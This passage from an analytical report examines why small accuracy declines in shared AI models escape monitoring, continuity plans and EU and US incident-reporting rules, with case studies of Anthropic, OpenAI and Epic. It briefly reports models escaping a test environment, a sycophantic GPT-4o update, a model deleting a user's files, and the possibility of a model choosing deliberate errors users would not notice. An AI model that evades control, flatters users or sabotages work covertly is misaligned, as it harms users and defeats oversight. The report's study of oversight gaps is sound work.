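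Complaints are a weaker substitute. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated feedback requests or answer only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues also found too few agreed baselines, and too few thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action.

### How many organisations measure quality

HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at US companies in June 2026. It found that 88% measured the accuracy of their AI systems in production and 73% had staff review samples by hand. Infrastructure monitoring, used by 59%, typically tracks whether a system is running and how quickly it responds, so it would miss a model that gives slightly more wrong answers at the usual speed. About half relied on user feedback and incident reports to find problems after launch, and only 15%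 had a testing approach designed for AI. HFS Research carried out the survey with QualiZeal, a software-testing company that benefits if firms believe their testing is inadequate.

A larger survey covers American hospitals and an older kind of AI, which predicts outcomes such as a patient's risk of readmission. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of the hospitals using it in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% didn't know whether they did so for any. Many of these hospitals are in the position of integrators, since 80% used models from the company that supplied their patient-records software.

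Among the systems Pan and colleagues surveyed, 74% of those with an answer to this question relied on people to check results, and 52% used another language model as a judge. Two of the interviewed teams did something close to the audits in the example. They sent results to experts when the judge's confidence was low, and had people check a random sample of the rest.

These surveys reached different kinds of organisation, and respondents to the smaller surveys were probably more interested in testing than average. A more basic limitation is that none of the percentages measures how small a change the checks could detect. A hospital that reviews 50 cases a year and one that reviews 5,000 a month would both count as monitoring their models.

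### Monitoring without right answers

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) proposes a method called D3M for detecting a decline in a model's performance without knowing the right answers, or labels. It relies on the idea that equally plausible versions of a model will disagree more on cases the model handles badly.

D3M has three steps. First, the developer trains a classifier whose last layer represents a range of possible models instead of a single one. Next, the developer repeatedly takes a batch of familiar cases, draws many variants of the model from that range, and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. These rates show how much disagreement is normal. Finally, once the classifier is in use, the software does the same with each batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the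 disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches. With that setting, about one batch in ten will trigger an alarm even if nothing has changed.

The researchers tested D3M on data they knew would make the classifiers less accurate. With batches of 50, it detected the decline 99% of the time on tissue images from different hospitals, 74% on a new set of everyday photographs and 69% on heart-disease records. An earlier method, Detectron, did better on the photographs and the heart records, at 83% and 82%, but it needs the original training data. D3M's results on the heart records also varied widely between runs, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy hardly changed, D3M gave few false alarms.

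If the possible variants disagree no more on the new cases than on the familiar ones, D3M's chance of detecting a decline is provably no better than roughly its false-alarm rate, however large the batch. This can happen when the model and its variants are all confidently wrong in the same way.

D3M is designed to detect changes in the cases while the model stays fixed. In a shared shift, a provider's new version changes the model, and the cases may stay the same. An integrator that uses the model through an API usually can't retrain its last layer or draw variants of it. Someone would also have to remeasure normal disagreement after each new version, which could again make the decline the new baseline.

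For written work, a language-model judge is the more practical substitute. Its main advantage is that it can cheaply grade all 20,000 of a month's tasks. If it made mistakes as often as the imperfect reviewers described above, the integrator would have the 65,000 graded tasks it needed in a little over three months. But the judge's error rate would have to stay very steady. If the judge began to mark 1.24% of good results as errors instead of 1%, the recorded error rate would rise by as much as it would after the real shift. The judge might also change at the same time as the model it grades, especially if both come from the same provider.

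## Why continuity plans and incident-reporting rules are not triggered

The version change in the example would not activate any integrator's continuity plan, because 2.3% is within the 3% tolerance. Incident-reporting laws would rarely apply either. Nearly every trigger in these plans and laws concerns a single organisation, and many also require a service to stop, whereas the model in the example keeps running and gets a few more answers wrong.

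### What a continuity plan contains

Most continuity plans name an essential service, the longest disruption the organisation could tolerate, a trigger and a fallback. This is an invented plan for an insurer that uses the model to decide claims:

| Part of the plan | What the insurer has written | After the error rate rises to 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Essential service | Deciding claims within five working days | Decisions still arrive on time |
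| Longest tolerable disruption | Two working days | No disruption begins |
| Trigger | The model is unavailable for four hours, or its error rate passes 3% | The model is available and below 3% |
| Fallback | Staff decide claims by hand | Staff carry on with other work |

This plan at least includes an error rate in its trigger. A plan with only the four-hour limit would ignore wrong answers altogether.

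ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, allows for plans triggered by errors as well as by stoppages. It defines a disruption broadly, as an unplanned negative deviation from the organisation's expected delivery of products and services, which could include a rise in wrongly refused insurance claims. But most of the planning concerns how soon to resume activities that have stopped. The organisation works out how long it could go without each activity before the consequences became unacceptable, then sets a deadline for resuming it at some minimum capacity. These deadlines don't apply when an insurer is still processing claims but wrongly refusing more of them. The standard also requires organisations to set thresholds for starting a formal response. An insurer could include an error rate among them, but it would have to think of this itself.

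Britain's financial rules come closer to covering wrong output. Since March 2025, banks, insurers and certain other firms have had to stay within impact tolerances, which are limits on disruption to their important services. A firm must express each tolerance as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The Financial Conduct Authority advises firms to consider customers' losses and data integrity, and its suggested test scenarios include corrupted data as well as unavailable systems. A bank could therefore set a tolerance for wrong decisions, but only the time limit is compulsory.

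The British rules also cover more than the firm's own costs, because they define tolerable disruption by the harm to customers and markets. The guidance suggests that a firm consider the combined effect if several of its own important services fail because they rely on the same resource. A bank that followed this guidance would consider its mortgage and payments departments together, but not the other organisations that use the same model.

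Even if a small shift triggered the plan, the fallback might make things worse. Returning the claims to staff, who have a 4% error rate, would raise the insurer's harmful errors from 460 a month to 800. A second model might do better, but the best fallback would be the previous version, if the provider still offers it. Continuity planners choose fallbacks that are better than no service, but these may be worse than a service that makes slightly more errors.

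### Separate limits, one total

A plan comes into effect when one integrator passes its own limit, but the total damage is a sum over all integrators. An integrator's headroom, h, is the gap between its error tolerance and its baseline error rate. If every integrator's excess error rate stays within its headroom, no plan comes into effect. With n, u and c standing for tasks, the uncaught share and the cost per error, as before, the largest monthly damage that triggers no plan is:

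Σ (n × h × u × c)

In the example, each integrator has headroom of one percentage point, so it can make 200 extra errors a month before its plan is triggered. Together, the 1,000 integrators could make 200,000 extra errors and do $8 million of damage every month without triggering any plan. The actual shift uses three-tenths of this headroom and does $2.4 million of damage. Every new integrator adds its own headroom, so the total damage possible without triggering a plan has no fixed limit. With 10,000 integrators, it would be $80 million a month.

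This depends on no integrator having a much stricter limit than the rest. If one integrator in a hundred tolerates only 2.2% errors, perhaps because it handles drug doses, a group of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none would be about one in 23,000. In a large and varied group, at least one integrator's limit is almost certain to be low enough.

But the ten strict integrators would prevent only their own 600 extra errors a month, or 1% of the total. The rest of the group would benefit only if one of the ten traced the problem to the model and told the provider, and the provider fixed it. The strict integrators would also need to know they had exceeded their limit, which an audit sample of 500 tasks could not reliably show.

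A very large integrator can also be an exception if it sets its limit in money or the number of people affected, because the damage grows with the company. An integrator that acted whenever extra errors cost more than $100,000 a month would reach that limit if it were about 42 times as large as those in the example. Under a percentage limit, however, a single company that handled all 20 million of the group's monthly tasks and tolerated 3% errors would still be within its tolerance at 2.3%.

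An uneven shift can also push some integrators over their limits. A plan can have an outside trigger, such as a warning from the provider or another customer. This doesn't depend on the integrator's own error rate, but somebody else has to discover the shift first.

In theory, integrators could set their limits based on the group's total. To keep the group's extra errors to 10,000 a month, each integrator could allow an excess of at most 0.05 percentage points, or ten errors a month. With ten times as many integrators, each could allow only one. No integrator could operate under such a limit or measure whether it was meeting it.

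### The EU's financial resilience law

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required EU financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisors. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate report.

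A firm applies reporting thresholds only after it has decided that an incident occurred. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) quotes DORA's definition of an incident, an unplanned event or series of linked events that "compromises the security of the network and information systems" and harms data or services. A new model version that works as its provider intended, but wrongly refuses three more claims in a thousand, may not compromise security in any ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the definition includes harm to the integrity of data.

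An incident is major if it affects critical services and also meets at least two thresholds, according to the rule in Advisera's *Article 8*. One kind of data breach is enough by itself. These are the thresholds most relevant to the example:

| Criterion | Threshold | A financial firm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 | About 0.3% of cases |
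| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime for a critical service | Months, with no downtime |
| Cost to the firm | Over €100,000 | At most $2,400 a month |
| Geographical spread | Effects in at least two member states | Depends on where its clients are |
| Reputation | For example, repeated complaints from different clients | Possible |

If the firm recognised the shift as an incident, the shift could meet two of DORA's reporting thresholds despite the small numbers. It lasts far longer than 24 hours, and either repeated complaints or clients in a second country could meet the second threshold. DORA would then require the firm to report an error rate it considered acceptable. The firm is unlikely to recognise the shift as an incident, though, because no alarm has sounded and the extra complaints look like the ones it has always received.

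Judging by the 2025 data, small AI errors seem to escape reporting more because there is no recognisable event than because the damage is small. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, or about 282 a month. They classified most as major because of duration and downtime or the clients and transactions affected, while reputation played a part in only about 16%. Many incidents did little harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and 32% affected no transactions. Firms gave no costs for almost 40% of incidents and costs below €1,000 for about another 10%, although the authorities suspect that some firms wrongly left out staff time. Damage on the scale of sixty wrong decisions and $2,400 a month would not be unusual among these incidents. But 51% of them were system failures, which somebody usually notices.

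Under DORA, a firm must treat recurring small incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms check for this every month, except for microenterprises and some other small firms.

A rule that makes a firm add together minor incidents with the same root cause would be hard to apply to a small rise in errors. A firm that normally makes 400 errors a month, for example, would have to separate 60 new ones from the rest. The rule also applies only within one firm. If a hundred banks each had minor incidents with the same root cause, nobody would have a duty to add them together.

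The European Supervisory Authorities explain that when one event affects several firms, each firm reports only its own share of the impact, and only if the event is major for that firm. Under certain conditions, a supplier can send one combined report for all its affected customers, but only about an incident that is already major.

Incident reporting can reveal a shared cause when the damage at each firm is large enough. In February 2025 a storage fault stopped TARGET2, the euro area's system for large payments, for about ten hours, and the number of reports rose visibly. It rose again after the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April. Failures at third parties caused 29% of all major incidents, and many small banks rely on the same suppliers, so a single failure can lead to dozens of reports. A shift in a shared AI model could affect just as many firms without leading to any reports if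 the damage at each firm was too small.

### The parallel rule for digital companies

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, has a similar rule for cloud services, online marketplaces and certain other digital companies. Under *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (Springlex, 2024), minor incidents count as one significant incident if at least two happen within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together reach a financial loss of €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

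Only the company's own losses count towards the limit. An integrator in the example would be responsible for $14,400 of damage over six months, much of it borne by customers. Even if the integrator bore all of it, it would reach the limit only if its annual turnover were below about $290,000. The whole group causes €500,000 of damage in about a week, but no single company loses that much.

The preamble describes recurring incidents as a possible sign of weaknesses in a company's own cybersecurity management. That is a sensible reason to combine incidents within one company. When integrators share a shift, however, the weakness is in the provider's model, and each integrator's record contains only a small part of the evidence.

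### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider is the company responsible for the system, and will often be an integrator that has built it on another company's model. Contract review and ordinary customer service are usually not high-risk, so errors in that work would not have to be reported under Article 73, however many there were.

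A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction. A model can therefore trigger the reporting duty while it is still running, which makes this rule better suited to wrong output than most continuity plans. However, a drop in accuracy is reportable only if it causes one of the listed harms.

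No minimum number of victims applies to deaths and injuries. Suppose the thousand integrators used the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and one uncaught error in 1,000 seriously worsened a patient's condition. Across the group, such cases would rise from 320 to 368 a month. Each case could be reportable, but an integrator would have about one every three months both before and after the change. Each report would describe one patient, and nobody could tell from just a few reports that the model had become worse.

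The test of causation makes the shift itself even harder to report. Under the draft, a malfunction caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. If the new version makes all 400 of an integrator's old errors and 60 new ones, there is a 13% chance that a particular error resulted from the change. An investigator could show that a wrong answer harmed a patient, but could not show that the fall in accuracy probably caused that harm unless someone ran the same case through the old version.

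The European Commission suggests in its draft that breaches of fundamental rights should be reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". The draft gives no number for "large scale" and does not explain whether to add up the effects of one model across several companies' systems. Its examples mostly involve discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. A shift in a model's behaviour that wrongly rejected a few more people from every group would not resemble these examples, though a shift that mainly affected one ethnic group might be recognised as similar if somebody compared the groups.

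The Act also has a category for cross-border harm called "widespread infringement". It covers unlawful acts that harm people's collective interests in at least two member states other than the one where the act took place or the company is based. It also covers the same operator committing the same kind of infringement in at least three member states at once. A fault in a widely used model can easily reach three countries, but if a thousand integrators are each responsible for their own system, they are a thousand separate operators. A slightly less accurate model also does not necessarily break any law.

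Under the draft, even a clear widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, in which case the deadline falls from 15 days to two. A collection of minor incidents is therefore not reportable, however widespread.

Companies that already report under other laws often have a narrower reporting duty under the AI Act. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the draft takes the same approach to financial firms that already report under DORA. A bank whose credit model became slightly less accurate would therefore mainly have to consider DORA's thresholds.

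The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amendment of July 2026 moved the main requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble on EUR-Lex gives these dates for three sections of the Act, which do not include the incident-reporting duty in Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the start of that duty. But the delayed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty covers few systems until those rules apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, takes this view in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the later dates for incident reporting too. The same document still lists the Commission's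 guidance, published in September 2025, as a draft.

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty is more likely to reveal a shift that affects many organisations, because the company that changed the model can know about the change. But it also applies only after a serious incident, and a provider that never learns whether its model's answers were right cannot report the harm they did.

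The best-known AI incidents so far have been dramatic. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and where these affected the EU. A provider can answer fully without mentioning that a new version of its model handles insurance claims slightly worse.

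### California's SB 53 and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers the developers of the largest AI models. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, a risk counts as catastrophic under the bill only if the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

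The group in the example would need about 35 years to do $1 billion of damage. A group a hundred times as large would need just over four months, but the total would consist of millions of separate mistakes. Even if releasing one faulty version counted as a single incident, the definition would still exclude wrongly refused insurance claims, because it also requires the model to help create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

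Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of the model. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this clearly increases catastrophic risk, but a drop in a model's accuracy does not qualify on its own.

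From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but it can count only those reported to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that amendments made before the bill passed narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, limiting some kinds to those that actually cause harm. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Members of the public can report incidents too, but someone whose claim was refused would have no reason to think of reporting it under a law about catastrophes.

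Three bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would go further than SB 53 in controlling advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

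None of these powers depends on cumulative harm. A regulator could in principle use pre-release evaluations to compare a new version's accuracy with the old one's, which would be more useful here than waiting for an incident. But a version that gets three more claims in a thousand wrong would hardly count as dangerous to a regulator considering one user at a time, and it might be better than its predecessor at most other tasks. To justify blocking it, the regulator would have to multiply the small rise in the error rate by the amount of work people were likely to give the model.

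### The case for high thresholds

Lower thresholds would have a serious drawback. The European Commission argues that limiting reports to serious incidents is important because it spares authorities a stream of information that requires no action. In the example, the thousand integrators make 400,000 harmful errors a month even before the model changes. If they reported every one, they would send about 1,400 times as many reports as all the EU's financial firms sent under DORA in 2025. Reviewing each report for ten minutes would require about 400 full-time officials, most of whom would be reading about errors unrelated to a change in the model.

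Supervisors already have trouble with the smaller number of reports they receive now. The European Supervisory Authorities had to leave out about 15% of the major incidents from 2025 because they had not received final reports by February 2026. Some firms had entered dates in fields meant for amounts of money. One firm applied the criteria differently from everyone else for a long period, which inflated its sector's count. More reports of the same quality would make such distortions more common, and supervisors could easily mistake a real 15% rise in errors for a change in how firms filled in the form.

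Reporting also takes up the time of the people who have to repair the problem. When a bank's payment system fails, three reports in a little over a month are justified because the supervisor may need to warn other banks. Three reports about one wrongly refused claim would cost more than most such claims are worth. Small firms would find this hardest, which is one reason DORA exempts many of them from the monthly check for recurring incidents.

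Lowering the thresholds moderately would not solve the problem either. If every integrator had to report whenever its audit sample contained 15 or more errors, about 80 of the thousand would send a false report in an ordinary month. Each would then have to investigate, and would usually find nothing.

These are good reasons to keep high thresholds for reports that an official must read and act on, but much weaker reasons against collecting simple counts, whether a regulator or somebody else collects them. If each integrator reported how many tasks it had checked and how many errors it had found, the group would produce 2,000 numbers a month and no case files.

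## What happened when widely used AI services got slightly worse

Without such counts, most of what people know about small declines in shared AI models comes from accounts that providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published after users complained. An older case, a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, is different because the model was weak from the start and its users had little chance to notice.

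### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
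| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained basic mistakes | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Word selection | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. The share rose after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread traffic among its servers. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their next messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble.

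The fault had little effect on customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An integrator that sent 20,000 tasks a month directly to Anthropic would have had about 160 misrouted at the initial rate, while one that sent the same number through Vertex AI would have expected fewer than one a year. Comparing the two would have suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's own servers, but neither integrator had the other's figures.

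Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. The Decoder (2025) reported that complaints about the code Claude wrote increased mainly from late August. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the faults.

By late August, the routing fault had affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks without causing a comparable wave of complaints. Not every misrouted request got a wrong answer, and the postmortem does not estimate how many did. If three in eight had led to a harmful error, the error rate would have risen by 0.3 percentage points, the same as in the example of the thousand integrators. The complaints grew at about the time the other two faults began and the routing fault spread, so it is unclear from them which of the three faults people had noticed.

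Anthropic's tests did not capture the decline that users reported. Anthropic explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test's final result can look normal. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Even engineers who were looking for the word-selection fault found it hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

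### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next decline came from changes that Anthropic made on purpose, though it did not intend all their effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three dates:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because users had complained about long waits.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices.
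- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer.

The changes affected Claude Code, the assistant Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own AI agents. They did not affect the API, so companies that sent requests directly to the model would have seen no difference, but those that had built products with the SDK might have. Anthropic did not publish the share of users or requests affected, but said that most users kept the lower reasoning setting even after it made the alternatives easier to find.

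The lower setting lasted 34 days, the deletion bug 15 days and the word limits four. Together they cover almost seven weeks, from 4 March to 20 April.

Users again noticed first. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the early reports hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, who works at Sully.ai, complained that people "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". An integrator whose error rate rises slightly is likely to doubt its own work too.

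One customer, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are steps such as opening a file or running a command. According to the blog Rentier Digital, the number of files that Claude read before each edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0. Laurenzo could find this from the logs of what Claude had done, without checking whether any of the code was right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, though the symptoms match. Few integrators have that many records or someone with the time to study them.

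Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable, and Anthropic accepted the loss in exchange for speed. It was in effect setting an error tolerance, which was reasonable for users with simple tasks. The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and staff needed more than a week to find the cause.

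Several weeks of testing the word limits showed no decline. Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did only during the investigation, when it used a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. The effect on harmful errors in customers' work could have been larger or smaller than 3%.

Outside measurements do not establish how large the decline was. Nolan quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks, but this is one company's experience. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. These tests compared two models rather than the same tool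 before and after the changes, and a one-point difference is little evidence of a sharp decline.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers.

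ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded something was wrong and changed the model's instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports from users before the withdrawal, and OpenAI was also monitoring early usage and feedback.

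Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance.

Users' reactions therefore at first helped to hide this fault and later helped to reveal it. Part of the difference may be that the release reached far more people than the trial. If one user in 100,000 got a seriously disturbing answer in a given week, a week's trial with 10,000 people would probably produce none, but a release to 500 million would produce 5,000, and a few of those, if made public, could start an outcry. If the answers had been only a little too agreeable, users might have kept giving them good ratings.

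### A hospital model that was weaker than stated

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk and warns staff when it is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's accuracy was lower than Epic's figures from the start, so it could cause problems without getting any worse.

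The shortfall became widely known in 2021, three years after the release, when one hospital system tested the model on its own patients and found it much weaker than Epic had stated. Results at other hospitals varied greatly. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

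Epic's own tests may have been too favourable partly because the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by repeating that suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them locally.

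Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at all four. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its warning threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. With thresholds set this way, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with warnings.

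In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, four years after the 2021 check found its problem and three years after Epic had replaced it.

### More complaints, and a failure that was easy to see

Other cases since 2025 follow the same pattern as Anthropic's. After OpenAI launched a new model for its coding tool Codex on 15 September 2025, a growing number of users complained publicly that the tool had got worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) says that neither the staff's own use nor the main product figures gave any immediate evidence of this. The company still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. One of their first plans was to improve the feedback command so that users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug.

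In July 2026, Codex users detected a change by measuring it. Vaughan (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the amount of text GPT-5.6 Sol could take in at once in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, and that the release notes described this as a correction. One user also collected daily figures showing that responses had become up to 3.3 times slower. These changes are much easier to establish than a small rise in errors, because anyone can measure a text limit or a delay without knowing whether the answers are right.

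A rare error can also attract attention if it is too severe for users to overlook. In the same month, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this mostly happened when the user had given the model full access to the computer without the usual protections. He said the model then tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one, made a mistake and deleted the real folder.

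When requests to an AI service fail outright, the provider can respond within minutes. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC. Anthropic posted a notice at 17:29, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), and the failures ended in about two hours. The routing fault of 2025 affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but those requests still received answers, and the fault lasted a month.

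### The objection that someone will notice

These cases support a serious objection to worrying about hidden damage. When a service has millions of users, someone will notice a decline, post about it and find others with the same experience. Online forums then combine observations that no single customer could interpret. When Anthropic made its repairs in 2026, it said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made it possible to find the faults.

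In theory, public complaints could reveal the change. Suppose one harmful error in 1,000 leads to a public complaint. The thousand integrators in the example would then together produce about 400 complaints a month before the change and 460 after it. If people complained independently, the monthly total would normally vary by about 20, so a rise of 60 would stand out to anyone who counted every complaint.

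People do not complain independently. One popular post encourages others, and the number of users may grow by more than 15% in a few months, which would raise complaints even if the service had not changed. Complaints can also continue after a repair. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* describes users who still believed that Opus 4.7 had become worse weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn the word limits. They may have noticed another fault or become more suspicious, and we cannot tell which from the posts alone. A formal pool would count errors in checked work, and that count would depend less on people's mood.

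The objection's main weakness is that the known cases are the ones users could see. Users easily notice foreign characters in an English sentence, or an assistant that forgets what it was doing. Many of those who complained were programmers, who read the results closely and can run the code. By contrast, a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim sees one plausible letter. Complaints are also less likely when nobody reads the work as it happens. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that people notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude directly, but that in automated work it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

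Of these cases, Epic's model comes closest to a hidden failure. Staff saw its false alarms, but when it missed a patient, there was no warning for them to complain about. Hospitals learned how many patients it missed by comparing its scores with later diagnoses.

Even when users noticed problems, they may have missed the smallest declines. The 0.8% phase of the routing fault is known because the fault later grew to 16% and led to an investigation. Anthropic found the 3% drop from the word limits while investigating complaints about Claude Code. Without the larger problems, both might have lasted longer, and perhaps no one outside the company would have heard of them.

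The record includes only declines that someone noticed, so it cannot show how common unnoticed ones are. Finding those would require testing services without waiting for complaints, for example by regularly running the same tasks and checking the answers. Such testing matters even more if a model could make errors on purpose, because it could choose errors that users would not notice.

### The damage nobody added up

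None of these accounts gives a total for the damage. For the routing fault, Anthropic published the dates and the share of requests that went to the wrong server. The other quantities in the damage formula, including the damage from an uncaught error, are unknown. For the 2026 changes and the GPT-4o update, the providers gave the dates but not the share of answers that were worse. Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's model predicted sepsis but did not count the patients harmed because a hospital relied on it.

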